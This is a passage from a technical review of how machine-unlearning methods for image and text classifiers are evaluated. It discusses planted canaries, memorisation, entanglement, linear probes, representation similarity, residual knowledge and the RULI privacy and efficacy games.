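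Measured by generalised exposure, which accounts for what a retrained model would do, Forsaken also went further past retraining on ordinary data than on planted data in three of its five datasets. Its forgetting rates were lower on ordinary data, which may seem to contradict the results above, but the forgetting rate does not account for what a retrained model would do.

Baluta and colleagues also warn that if many canaries share a fixed opening, as in *The Secret Sharer*, the model may learn the pattern and represent them all similarly. Making one canary less likely could then make the others less likely too, and the unlearning method would look more effective than it is. To avoid this, they used canaries with no fixed text.

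The warning matters most for scores based on a canary's raw probability. It matters less for exposure, which compares a canary with unseen strings that have the same opening and so should cancel out a change that affects only the opening. The groups of fifty planted pictures in *Learn to Forget* may have a similar problem, since a method that weakens a general link between skirts and birds could make all fifty pictures look forgotten.

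### Memorisation and entanglement

Zhao and colleagues identified two properties that make a forget set hard to unlearn, which helps to explain these differences. One is how strongly the network has memorised the examples, measured by the memorisation score. The other is entanglement, meaning how far the forget set and the retain set overlap in the network's internal representation of the data. They took this representation, or embedding, from the layer just before the final classification and computed:

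entanglement = (variance within the retain set + variance within the forget set) / (½ × (squared distance from the retain set's mean to the overall mean + squared distance from the forget set's mean to the overall mean))

The score is low when each set forms a tight cluster and the clusters lie far apart. To obtain forget sets with different scores, Zhao and colleagues ranked the training pictures by their distance from the centre of all the embeddings. The 3,000 most distant pictures formed the least entangled forget set, which scored about 310 on CIFAR-10. A forget set of pictures nearer the centre scored about 1,612.

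They judged unlearning by a "tug-of-war" score, which rewards a network for matching the retrained network's accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets:

ToW = (1 − gap on forget set) × (1 − gap on retain set) × (1 − gap on test set)

If the accuracies differ by 10 points on the forget set and 5 points on each of the others, the score is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81. A perfect match scores 1. The scores on CIFAR-10 were:

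| Method | Low memorisation | High memorisation | Low entanglement | High entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.988 | 0.231 | 0.944 | 0.759 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.933 | 0.760 | 0.952 | 0.908 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.938 | 0.325 | 0.929 | 0.766 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.886 | 0.783 | 0.618 |
| Random labels | 0.709 | 0.877 | 0.767 | 0.443 |

The random-label method trains the network to give the forget set arbitrary labels. SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. These two methods do better on strongly memorised pictures, while the others do worse. A retrained network usually gets a strongly memorised picture wrong, so forcing a wrong answer brings the unlearned network close to the retrained one. The retrained network gets a barely memorised picture right, and on those pictures both methods did worse than no unlearning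 at all.

The effect of entanglement is harder to isolate because the more entangled sets were also more memorised. On CIFAR-10, the average memorisation score rose from 0.084 in the least entangled set to 0.390 in the most entangled. This probably explains much of why the score with no unlearning fell from 0.944 to 0.759. But it cannot explain why the scores for SalUn and random labels also fell, because higher memorisation alone should have raised them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training the model to mislabel a picture also changes the labels it gives to retained pictures close to that one in the embedding.

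A model trained on CIFAR-10 with planted images of skirts should memorise the skirts strongly, at least as a group. Their entanglement with the retained data should be low, because CIFAR-10 has no clothing. A model also has to memorise a planted STL-10 bird labelled "truck", but that image's entanglement is probably high, because it resembles thousands of retained birds.

Liu and colleagues did not measure the skirts' entanglement, so the idea that it is low is still only a guess. Training might even increase it. To label a skirt "bird", the network has to give the skirt an embedding that its final layer classifies as a bird, and that embedding may be close to those of real birds.

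Naturally memorised pictures do not seem to have this combination. The 3,000 most memorised CIFAR-10 pictures had an entanglement score of 14,737, about nine times that of the "high entanglement" set in the table. The formula may exaggerate their entanglement because it uses the distance between averages. Outliers scattered in every direction have an average close to the centre, so their score can be high even if each is far from the retained pictures. Measuring how close each forgotten picture is to its nearest retained pictures would give a clearer answer.

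Checking how strongly a network memorises planted pictures would take little computation. In *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, Zhao and Triantafillou (2024) tested substitutes for the memorisation score. The best was the network's average confidence in a picture's label during training. Its rank correlation with the score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, and computing it took less than a fifth of the time needed to retrain one network.

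The choice of forget set can change which method looks best. Zhao and colleagues found that SalUn scored highest on strongly memorised CIFAR-10 pictures. When they used a forget set with equal numbers of weakly, moderately and strongly memorised pictures, SalUn scored 0.731, while further training on the retain set scored 0.849. A researcher who had tested only on strongly memorised outliers would have chosen SalUn, the worse of these two methods for the mixture.

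### Damage to closely related data

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, measured this kind of damage more directly by splitting the retain set into data closely related to the forget set and everything else. They trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 broad categories, each made up of five classes. The forget set was one class, aquarium fish, from the fish category. The other four fish classes were the related data. Accuracy on the training pictures after unlearning was:

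| Method | Aquarium fish (forget set) | Other fish | All other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.99% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Further training on the retain set | 76.67% | 99.47% | 99.47% |
| Gradient ascent | 70.53% | 72.75% | 91.33% |
| SalUn | 3.20% | 52.27% | 86.35% |
| DELETE | 0.00% | 3.57% | 98.37% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 0.00% | 98.17% | 98.44% |

DELETE, a method designed for removing whole classes, almost completely destroyed the network's ability to recognise other fish. The network's average accuracy on the whole retain set after DELETE works out at about 94.5%, which hides this loss because the other fish make up only four of the 99 retained classes.

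Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing happen with photographs of celebrities. They trained a network to sort the faces in CelebA by sex and by whether the person was smiling, then made it forget a subgroup of one class, defined by age and the absence of glasses. Both gradient ascent and DELETE reduced accuracy on the rest of that class to zero, while accuracy on the other classes stayed above 97%.

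A planted picture of a skirt has no related pictures in the CIFAR-10 retain set. If a method made the network stop recognising everything that looked like clothing, the damage would not show up in any accuracy figure for CIFAR-10. STL-10 birds planted with the label "truck" do have related pictures, so it would be easy to add a separate accuracy figure for CIFAR-10 birds to the test.

Cheng and colleagues avoid most of the damage by unlearning in two stages. They first raise the error on the forget set while holding the error on unrelated data steady. They then reduce the error on related data, using only weight changes that, for small steps, barely affect the other two errors.

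Repairing the network's accuracy on other fish also made it recognise some aquarium fish again, even when the average error on the forget set was held steady, because larger errors on the remaining aquarium fish offset the change. The method therefore adds a penalty for changing the whole distribution of errors. Without this penalty, accuracy on the forget set rose to 18.87%.

Cheng and colleagues want accuracy on the forget set to be as low as possible, rather than close to that of a retrained network. A network retrained without aquarium fish would learn the category from four other kinds of fish and would probably still label many aquarium fish correctly. An accuracy of 0% would then be too low by the retraining standard, and aiming for it may do more damage than unlearning requires. But retraining would not make a network fail on the other fish, so DELETE's result is a failure by either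 standard.

### Removing outliers exposes other examples

Removing data can also affect the privacy of the people whose data remains. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (*The Privacy Onion Effect*, 2022) used the LiRA attack to find the 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures whose presence in the training set was easiest to detect. Most were atypical, and some had wrong labels. The researchers removed these pictures, trained new networks on the other 45,000 and repeated the attack.

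At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack originally identified 1.5% of all the training pictures, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were harder to attack. If each picture's vulnerability were fixed, the attack should still have identified 0.1% of those 45,000 after the easier ones were removed. Instead it identified 0.6%, because some pictures that had been safe became vulnerable once the more extreme ones were gone.

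Carlini and colleagues found that removing 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 hardest to attack, had almost no effect on the attack, so the smaller training set was not the cause. Measurement noise was not the cause either, since 4,974 of the 5,000 most vulnerable pictures were the same across two independent sets of 100,000 networks. The researchers suggest that a picture can become an outlier when more extreme outliers are removed. For example, if a training set has two photos of an unusual kind of bird, removing one leaves the other as the only example.

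In one check, they replaced the 5,000 removed pictures with 5,000 CIFAR-100 pictures that had random labels. If removing pictures had exposed others by freeing capacity to memorise them, the planted pictures should have used up that capacity and prevented the effect. Other pictures were still exposed, so the planted outliers did not protect them as the natural ones had. This suggests that removing planted outliers would expose few other pictures, though the experiment did not test that directly.

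The effect appears even after full retraining, so it comes from removing the data, not from a fault in an unlearning method. It may be much smaller for an ordinary deletion request, since Carlini and colleagues removed 10% of the training set.

### The direction of the bias for each kind of method

Planted outliers are good for detecting when an unlearning method removes too little of the forget set's influence, a failure that a random forget set might miss. They are much less useful for detecting when a method removes too much, because the retain set contains few similar examples on which the model's performance could drop.

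Planted canaries make gradient ascent look slower, but also much safer, than it would be on ordinary sentences. A developer who used canaries to choose the number of steps could seriously damage the model when unlearning ordinary text.

Tests on planted outliers favour relabelling methods such as SalUn for two reasons. These methods do best on strongly memorised examples, and a planted skirt has few neighbours whose labels could change along with its own. Good results on planted data are therefore weak evidence that these methods suit ordinary deletion requests. The tests could favour methods like DELETE even more, since those methods do their worst damage to related data.

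Further training on the retain set probably looks worse on planted outliers than on ordinary data. It scored 0.760 on strongly memorised pictures and 0.933 on barely memorised ones, and it did little harm to related data. But when Hayes and colleagues used it on planted text in PaLM 2, it hid random characters better than invented facts or false answers, so not every kind of planted text may make the method look worse.

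Forsaken's forgetting rates on planted data carry over fairly well to ordinary data on four of the five datasets when retraining is the reference. The CIFAR-100 result suggests that planted data makes Forsaken look somewhat better at removal than it is on ordinary pictures that the network has memorised. Liu and colleagues report catastrophic forgetting rates only for planted data, so it is unknown whether planted data also biases the measurement of Forsaken's side effects.

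Full retraining and SISA remove the forget set completely whether it is planted or ordinary, so planting cannot bias a test of whether they removed it. Planting could still hide the onion effect, which occurs even when removal is perfect.

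## Whether a good score shows that the data is gone

A network treated with Forsaken can get the same forgetting rate as a retrained network even if it still holds information about the planted pictures. The retrained network has never processed them, whereas Forsaken starts from a network that has memorised them and changes its weights until an oracle stops recognising them.

### A method that aims at its own test

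Forsaken pushes the network's confidence vectors for the planted items towards its vectors for unseen items, and the oracle evaluates the same vectors. Liu and colleagues therefore optimise and measure almost the same thing. A high forgetting rate shows that the optimisation worked, but it would be stronger evidence that the data was removed if the method had not targeted the outputs.

Suppose a company left the original network unchanged and added a filter that recognises the 200 planted pictures and replaces their confidence vectors with typical vectors for unseen pictures. The forgetting rate would be close to 100%, the catastrophic forgetting rate would be zero, and test accuracy would stay the same. But the system would still contain everything the original network had memorised.

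Forsaken changes weights that the network uses for every picture, so it is not a filter. But it scored higher than retraining in five of the six pairings, although no method can remove more of the pictures' influence than retraining without them does. One would expect such scores from a method designed to change the outputs.

Liu and colleagues also plotted 100 training items, 100 test items and 100 planted items before and after unlearning. The planted items started among the training items and moved towards the test items. However, each item's position came from its three highest probabilities, so the plots show the same outputs again and are not separate evidence.

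The best reply to this objection is the check with a white-box oracle, which also uses information from inside the network. Forsaken's forgetting rates were nearly the same with both oracles:

| Pairing | White-box | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | 97.02% | 97.62% |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 98.29% | 98.29% |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 96.58% | 95.73% |
| IMDB and customer reviews | 97.44% | 98.46% |
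| Reuters (35-11) | 96.88% | 96.35% |
| News (15-5) | 96.29% | 97.53% |

If both oracles flagged the same number of items before unlearning, the differences amount to at most two items per pairing. The starting counts do seem to match, because every white-box rate gives a whole number of items when applied to the first oracle's starting counts. But two different oracles would be unlikely to agree exactly in all six pairings, so Liu and colleagues may have reused the first oracle's counts. In that case, only the counts after unlearning come from the white-box oracle.

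The check makes it unlikely that Forsaken only exploited a weakness in one classifier, but it is weaker evidence that the information is gone. The white-box oracle may have relied mostly on the outputs, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much the internal information contributed. They also give no white-box rate for retraining, so there is no reference for judging whether 97% is the right result. Even if the oracle can no longer detect whether a picture was in the training set, the model might retain other traces of it, such as a tendency to treat skirts as birds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they cannot guarantee that Forsaken hides the "indirect footprint" of the forgotten data.

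### Information that survives below the output

Most layers of an image classifier turn a picture x into an embedding φ(x), a list of numbers that describes it. A final linear layer then computes a score for each class k:

score for class k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

An unlearning method can change a network's answers by adjusting only the final weights w_k and b_k. This leaves the embeddings unchanged, including anything in them that came from the forget set.

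Three recent studies tested for information that survives unlearning in this way. They removed ordinary classes, or half of a class, from standard datasets, and none of them planted data.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* uses linear probes. The researchers froze all layers except the last, trained a new final layer on the full dataset, including the forgotten classes, and measured how well the result recognised test pictures from those classes. They removed one class from CIFAR-10, one from CIFAR-100 and 20 from Tiny ImageNet, among other settings. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten classes:

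| Network | CIFAR-10, normal output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, probe | Tiny ImageNet, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% | 75.00% | 66.08% |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 77.35% | 85.20% | 30.36% |
| Random labels | 0.00% | 92.49% | 79.00% | 57.82% |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 92.57% | 77.80% | 56.52% |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 74.79% | 72.40% | 56.90% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00% | 67.09% | 67.20% | 54.68% |

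SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with further training on the retain set.

After random-label unlearning, the CIFAR-10 network never predicted the forgotten class, but a probe recovered almost all of the original accuracy. When the researchers tracked this method as it removed the airplane class, accuracy at the output fell to nearly zero within the first few steps, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout.

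However, a probe also recovered 77% accuracy from the retrained network, which had never trained on the forgotten class. The probe trains on pictures of that class, and features learned from other classes, such as edges and shapes, are often good enough to distinguish it. High probe accuracy alone therefore does not show that information survived unlearning, and the relevant figure is how far the accuracy exceeds that of a probe on the retrained network.

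By that standard, random labels and SalUn left an excess of about 15 points on CIFAR-10, but SCRUB and NegGrad+ left none. No method left an excess on the single CIFAR-100 class. The evidence is much stronger when a network must forget several classes. With 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, all four methods in the table were more than 24 points above retraining. All seven existing methods tested also exceeded retraining when they removed three classes from CIFAR-10 or ten from CIFAR-100.

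The researchers explain the gap between outputs and embeddings through neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The embeddings of each class gather tightly around their average μ_k, these averages spread as far apart as possible, and each final weight vector w_k lines up with its own class average. If gradient ascent then removes class k without changing the embeddings, the best solution has this form:

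w_k = −(1 − γ) μ_k, with γ between 0 and 1

The weight vector for the forgotten class now points directly away from the embeddings of that class's pictures, so the network never assigns the pictures to that class. But their embeddings are as distinct as before.

The proof assumes that the embeddings stay fixed, so the researchers tested unlearning that could change only the final layer. When removing one CIFAR-10 class, the random-label method still reduced accuracy on that class to zero. Accuracy on the retained classes was 93.4%, compared with 92.9% when the method could change the whole network. Six of the seven methods reached zero or near-zero accuracy on the removed classes by changing only the final layer, when removing one or three classes. A score based on the outputs therefore cannot distinguish these networks from ones whose embeddings changed.

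The same thing could happen with planted images of skirts labelled "bird". A method might adjust the final layer until skirts no longer get that label, while the earlier layers still place skirts close to birds. To check this, an experimenter could measure the distance between skirts and birds in the unlearned network's embeddings and compare it with the distance in a network retrained without the skirts.

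### Similarity to the retrained network

Probes measure whether a new classifier can recover a class. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) instead compared whole sets of embeddings, at a larger scale. The study removed 100 random classes from networks trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million pictures. Its similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), records how similar the embeddings of each pair of pictures are in one network and compares this pattern with another network's. A CKA of 100% means the patterns match.

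Pseudo-labelling gives the most informative result. It retrains the model on each forgotten picture, using the most likely label among the remaining classes. Judged by accuracy and a membership attack, unlearning nearly succeeded. Accuracy on the forgotten classes fell from 79.2% to 1.0%, while accuracy on the retained classes was 79.5%, compared with 76.0% after full retraining. The membership attack classified 99% of the forgotten pictures as non-members.

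CKA gave a different picture. Kim and colleagues measured it on three other image collections:

| Network compared with the retrained one | Office-Home | CUB | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.8% | 82.1% | 81.8% |
| After pseudo-labelling | 91.6% | 84.7% | 84.5% |

Pseudo-labelling closed only about 15% to 18% of the gap between the original network and the retrained one. All nine unlearning methods in the comparison produced networks more similar to the original than to the retrained one.

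Some methods failed in the opposite direction, scoring well on the membership attack because the whole network had collapsed. After gradient ascent, the attack classified 98% of the forgotten pictures as non-members, but the network labelled only 11.4% of the retained pictures correctly, and its CKA with the retrained network was about 10% or less.

A weakness of these comparisons is that the unlearned network starts from the original's weights, while the retrained network starts from scratch. Two networks retrained from different random starts would not match perfectly either, so some of the remaining gap may be due to chance. Measuring the similarity between two retrained networks would show how much.

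Removing random classes also changes the embeddings little, even with full retraining, because similar classes remain. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, with the classes most similar to the comparison pictures as the ones to forget. As they increased the number of forgotten classes from 100 to 300, pseudo-labelling still scored well on accuracy, but its embeddings grew less similar to the retrained network's. This growing difference is harder to attribute to random starts alone.

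CKA would probably not help much with a single hospital letter. Kim and colleagues warn that removing one example is unlikely to change the overall pattern enough for CKA to detect. Two hundred planted pictures among 25,000 might pose the same problem, unless the experimenter computed it only on pictures like the planted ones.

### Traces near a forgotten picture

A network might also behave like the retrained one on a forgotten picture but not on slightly altered copies of it. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, call this residual knowledge. For a forgotten picture with label y, they add small random changes of size up to τ and compute:

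residual knowledge = Pr[unlearned network predicts y] / Pr[retrained network predicts y]

If the unlearned network correctly labels 90 of 100 noisy copies of an airplane and the retrained network correctly labels 75, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 suggests that some of the data's influence remains after unlearning, and a ratio below 1 suggests that unlearning removed too much.

Hsu and colleagues removed half of the pictures in one class of CIFAR-10. When they changed the forgotten pictures by about 0.03, which is hard to see, more than 7% still showed residual knowledge. Further training on the retain set left nearly as much residual knowledge as the original network had. Gradient ascent gave a ratio below 1 even without changes to the pictures, so it had overshot.

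On a smaller five-class version of the task, a method based on a linear approximation of the network came close to retraining on the usual accuracy and membership scores, with an average gap of 3.2 points. But its residual knowledge stayed above 1, so the good scores on the original pictures did not extend to pictures close to them.

Hsu and colleagues also argue mathematically that such disagreements are inevitable, even when the unlearned and retrained networks satisfy the (ε, δ) definition. Their lower bound on the probability of a disagreement at or near a given input is:

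2δ / (1 − e^−ε) × (1 − a term that shrinks with the number of pixels and the size of the change)

This result is weak in practice. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the bound is at most about 3 in 100,000, and with δ = 0 it is zero. The proof also assumes that the two networks agree on no more than half of all possible inputs. The experiments are much better evidence that residual knowledge matters. However, two separately retrained networks would also disagree near some pictures, and how often they do would be a useful baseline for the 7%.

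Hsu and colleagues propose RURK to reduce residual knowledge. It trains the model on the retain set while raising its error on altered copies of the forgotten pictures. RURK kept the ratio close to 1 for small changes to the pictures and pushed it lower for larger ones. But it has the same problem as Forsaken, because it trains on something very similar to what the test measures.

Relearning time is more independent of RURK's objective. Hsu and colleagues counted the passes of further training a network needed before its error on the forget set was almost as low as the original network's. The retrained CIFAR-10 network needed about 17. NegGrad+ needed only one, although its average gap to retraining on accuracy and membership scores was nearly the same as RURK's, so it had probably kept much of the information it should have lost. RURK's error was still not that low after 30 passes. This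 rules out the same retention of information in RURK, but it also suggests that RURK made the pictures harder to learn than they are for a network that never trained on them.

The ratio could be hard to interpret with planted data. A retrained network might label none of the noisy copies of a skirt "bird", which would make the denominator zero. If it labelled one copy in 100 "bird" and the unlearned network labelled five, the ratio would be 5, even though both networks rarely gave the planted label. The difference between the two probabilities would be easier to interpret.

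### Particular examples or a whole concept

Even a network that matches the retrained one in every respect may not satisfy the person who requested removal. If a company deletes one photo of a hospital letter but keeps fifty others, retraining removes the influence of that photo, but the network can still recognise hospital letters. This satisfies a request to withdraw the photo, but not a request to stop the network from recognising hospital letters.

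Triantafillou and colleagues want separate names for these goals. Let A(D) be a model trained on dataset D, and let S be the forget set. Let S_full be all the examples in D that show the concept or behaviour in question. The two goals then have different reference models:

untraining: match A(D without S)

unlearning: match A(D without S_full)

In this narrower sense, "unlearning" has to generalise from the examples in S to the rest of S_full. Most researchers, including Liu and colleagues, use the word for both goals. Triantafillou and colleagues object that this leads researchers to choose unsuitable tests and to expect methods built for one goal to achieve the other.

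In an experiment by Hsu and colleagues, a network retrained without half of one class still labelled about 90% of the removed pictures correctly, because it had learned the class from the other half. That accuracy was therefore the right result for untraining, but it would have been an almost complete failure if the goal had been to remove the whole concept.

Planted pictures test untraining. Suppose an experimenter adds fifty pictures of skirts labelled "bird" to CIFAR-10 and then tries to remove all fifty. CIFAR-10 contains no other clothing, so S and S_full are the same. The experiment therefore tests both goals at once, because both have the same reference, a network that has never trained on a skirt.

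Suppose the method has to remove only 20 of the 50 skirts. A network retrained with the other 30 would probably still label the 20 "bird", so successful untraining should leave most of those labels unchanged. Successful unlearning would require the network to lose the link between skirts and birds, even for the 30 skirts outside the forget set, so one set of outputs cannot satisfy both goals.

Membership inference would be a poor test of the broader goal. An oracle might classify all 20 forgotten skirts as non-members while the network still recognised every other skirt. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore reject membership inference as a test of unlearning, though they accept it as a test of untraining.

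The default experiment in *Learn to Forget* probably covers every planted skirt, so its results are relevant to both goals. The STL-10 pairing is less clear because the forget set alone doesn't show which concept the experimenter means. If the concept is "birds labelled as trucks", the forget set probably contains all of it. If the concept is "birds", thousands of examples remain in CIFAR-10, and removing them was never the aim.

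Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the existing terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" are ambiguous, because removing particular data can have no effect, affect only that data, or remove a whole concept. Their own definition avoids this ambiguity by naming a reference model, but it requires someone to identify S_full, which may be impossible for a vague behaviour. Some abilities, such as detecting edges, come from so many examples that no natural S_full exists. This is a smaller problem for planted data, because the experimenter knows exactly what they added.

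### Conditions for interpreting a score

Some scores are uninformative for more basic reasons, such as a forget set that the model never memorised. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) propose checks that an experiment should pass before anyone interprets its results. They study models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures, and compare each unlearned model with a reference model fine-tuned only on the retain set.

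Their checks cover three parts of the experiment:

1. Conditioning. The original model must answer at least 15 percentage points more of the forget set correctly than the reference does. The two models' accuracy on the retain set may differ by at most 3 points, and no forgotten question may have a duplicate in the retain set.
2. Measurement. The scoring rule must give correct answers clearly higher marks than wrong ones.
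3. Execution. The code must carry out the intended training procedure.

Common experiments can fail each check. MMBench, a standard benchmark, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats questions with the answers reordered. A random split therefore leaves duplicates of about half the forgotten questions in the retain set. On another benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, the original model answered only 18.9% of the forgotten questions correctly, and the reference answered 6.2% correctly. With so little to remove, differences between unlearning methods would be about as large as sampling error.

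Khan and colleagues tested a lenient scoring rule that accepts any answer containing the correct letter. With the answer options left out of the prompt, a model that had not trained on the questions scored 87%. When the researchers marked a wrong letter as correct, the model still scored 84%, so the rule barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Using it reduced the apparent memorisation of MMBench questions from 18 points to 4.

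Coding errors were just as damaging. Correct training raised accuracy on the forget set by 31 points more than on test questions. Training for only one pass reduced this difference to 2 points, and computing the loss over the whole prompt instead of just the answer removed it. Both faulty runs finished without an error message.

Khan and colleagues then produced 234 unlearned models from settings that passed the checks. They used six methods at three learning rates, which control how strongly each step changes the weights. To measure closeness to retraining, they added two gaps:

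D = |difference in forget accuracy| + |difference in retain accuracy|

Of the 170 models that kept at least 70% accuracy on the retain set, 78% were closer to the reference on this measure than the original model was, but 94% were farther from it in their internal activations. This is stronger evidence that outputs and internal activations can move in different directions than the ImageNet comparison is, because here the original and the reference started from the same pretrained model and used the same random seed.

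Lower forget accuracy did not always mean that a model was closer to the reference. In the experiments with the main model, LLaVA, the methods with the lowest forget accuracy tended to be closest to the reference at the lowest learning rate. At the highest learning rate, the ranking reversed, because strong updates pushed forget accuracy far below the reference's and damaged the rest of the model. Success against a membership attack showed no reliable relation to D. In one setting, the attack separated forgotten from unseen questions better for the reference than for the original model, even though the reference had never trained on the forgotten questions. Khan and colleagues used a population attack, so these results are not evidence against per-example attacks such as U-LiRA.

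Passing the checks does not prove that a model has forgotten anything, and the thresholds are judgement calls. MLLMU-Bench would have passed the memorisation check if the threshold had been 12 points instead of 15. The checks are still useful for planted data. If the oracle's classifications replace correct answers, the six pairings in *Learn to Forget* easily meet the memorisation requirement, because the share of planted items that the oracle flagged was at least 56 points higher before unlearning than after retraining. The measurement check would need a matched set of unplanted items to reveal the oracle's false alarms.

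The STL-10 pairing would fail the requirement for stable accuracy on retained data. The network with planted pictures had a training accuracy 3.8 points below the clean network's, and the gap is still about 3.5 points without the planted pictures. The other five pairings have gaps of less than 1.5 points. Before using the STL-10 pairing to compare unlearning methods, an experimenter should train the original network until it fits the ordinary pictures about as well as the clean network does.

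## Forget sets drawn from real, mislabelled or corrupted images

Experimenters can also test unlearning on an image classifier by drawing the forget set from the benchmark's own training images instead of planting out-of-distribution ones. They can leave these images unchanged or alter some of the labels. This choice determines how a retrained network would classify the forget set, and therefore what an unlearning method should achieve.

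### Random and highly memorised pictures

Most image benchmarks draw the forget set at random. This imitates real deletion requests reasonably well, because people who withdraw a photo don't usually know whether the network memorised it. But a random set gives an unlearning method little to remove, so it is better for detecting needless damage than incomplete removal.

Even without planted data, a forget set made of the most memorised training images gives an unlearning method much more to remove, but finding those images takes extra computation.

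Real forget sets probably contain both kinds. The mixed CIFAR-10 set that Zhao and colleagues used to compare methods combined the 1,000 least memorised pictures, the 1,000 most memorised and the 1,000 with scores closest to 0.5. They also tried unlearning it in stages:

| Procedure | Tug-of-war score |
|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set, all 3,000 pictures at once | 0.849 |
| The same method, on three random groups in turn | 0.712 |
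| The same method, on the low, middle and high groups in turn | 0.937 |
| No unlearning for the low group, further training for the middle, SalUn for the high | 0.965 |

Splitting the forget set at random made the result worse, so the improvement came from grouping pictures by memorisation. The best procedure left a third of the forget set alone. A mixed set of known composition can therefore be more informative than a purely random or purely memorised one, because it shows whether a method treats both kinds of picture appropriately.

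A high rank does not guarantee strong memorisation, however. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) built similar mixed sets for transformers, a newer kind of image network that usually starts from weights pretrained on a large photo collection. They ranked pictures by the network's confidence during training. On CIFAR-10, a retrained ResNet-18 labelled about 50% of the forget set correctly, while a retrained ViT-Small transformer labelled 94%. Pretraining had enabled the transformer to recognise even most of the pictures ranked as highly memorised.

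The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-100, at 69% for ViT-Small and 64% for a ResNet-50. Experimenters who use a pretrained network should therefore first check the retrained network's accuracy on the forget set. If it is close to the original network's accuracy, there is little to unlearn even from the top-ranked images. Planted skirts labelled "bird" should be less affected, because pretraining on real photos would not teach a network that label.

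*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* describes another approach, in which an optimiser searches for the forget set that is hardest to unlearn by further training on the retain set. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) built worst-case forget sets this way, each containing 1% to 20% of CIFAR-10. On these sets, methods that do not relabel images often followed a similar trend to retraining, while relabelling methods differed from it substantially.

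This is surprising, because relabelling methods did best on strongly memorised pictures. The hardest pictures in this sense may therefore be ones that a network still recognises after retraining without them, rather than the most memorised ones. Forcing a wrong label on such pictures is a mistake. Which pictures count as "worst-case" depends on the unlearning method and the measure that guide the search.

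### RULI's two games

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, use highly memorised pictures in a different way. Their framework, RULI, hides such pictures among others in the forget set and then attacks only the memorised ones. It also separates two questions that earlier tests often combined:

- Privacy leakage: can an attacker who has only the unlearned network tell which pictures it once trained on?
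- Efficacy: does the network treat a forgotten picture as a network that never trained on it would?

RULI defines each question as a game between a challenger, who trains and unlearns the network, and an adversary. The privacy game works as follows:

1. The adversary chooses a set of target pictures. Some of them are in the training set and others are not.
2. The challenger trains a network and then unlearns the targets that were in the training set, along with the rest of the forget set.
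3. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, they pick a target that the network has unlearned. On tails, they pick a target that it never trained on.
4. The adversary sees the unlearned network's output for that picture and guesses which case it is.

The efficacy game differs only when the coin lands on tails. The adversary then gets an output from a network that was never trained on the picture and has not gone through unlearning.

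To play these games, the evaluator trains shadow models in which each target has different roles and fits a smooth curve to the outputs for each role. This avoids the assumption of a bell curve, which failed in one case for U-LiRA. The evaluator then computes two ratios for a target z:

privacy ratio = p(output | z unlearned) / p(output | z never trained on, other pictures unlearned)

efficacy ratio = p(output | z unlearned) / p(output | z never trained on, nothing unlearned)

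A high ratio is evidence that the network trained on z and then unlearned it. The denominators differ because unlearning can change a network's outputs even for pictures it never trained on. Suppose a network that has never trained on a certain picture of a bird gives the correct label a probability of 80%. An unlearning method makes the network less confident in general, so the probability falls to 60% whether or not the picture was in the training set. An attacker can't tell from the unlearned network's output whether the picture was in the training set, so there is no privacy leak. But a retrained network would give the label 80%, so the method fails the efficacy test.

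Something like this happened with ℓ1-sparse unlearning, which deletes the network's smallest weights and then trains it further on the retain set. On CIFAR-10, RULI's accuracy was 54.4% in the privacy game, close to chance, but 81.1% in the efficacy game. U-LiRA would not separate these results, because it uses retrained networks as its reference but takes its outputs only from the unlearned network.

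The efficacy game is still only a partial comparison with retraining. Its comparison network never trained on the target picture but did train on others in the forget set, whereas full retraining would use only the retain set.

### Vulnerable pictures as canaries

Naderloui and colleagues chose the targets by running LiRA on networks trained on half of CIFAR-10. They call a picture "vulnerable" if the attack can confidently detect that it was in the training set, and "protected" if the attack gives about the same result whether or not it was. They call vulnerable pictures "canaries" when they put them into a larger forget set, although these are ordinary training pictures, not planted ones.

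They then compared forget sets of 600 random pictures, 600 random pictures from one class, 600 vulnerable pictures, and a mixture of 600 vulnerable and 600 protected ones. The table shows the share of unlearned pictures that the privacy attack identified when it was allowed to raise a false alarm on 1% of pictures the network never trained on. Guessing would identify 1%. For the mixture, the figures cover only the vulnerable pictures:

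| Method | Random | One class | Vulnerable only | Vulnerable, in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 1% | 5% | 8.5% |
| GA+ | 7% | 3% | 6% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 4% | 21% | 18.5% |

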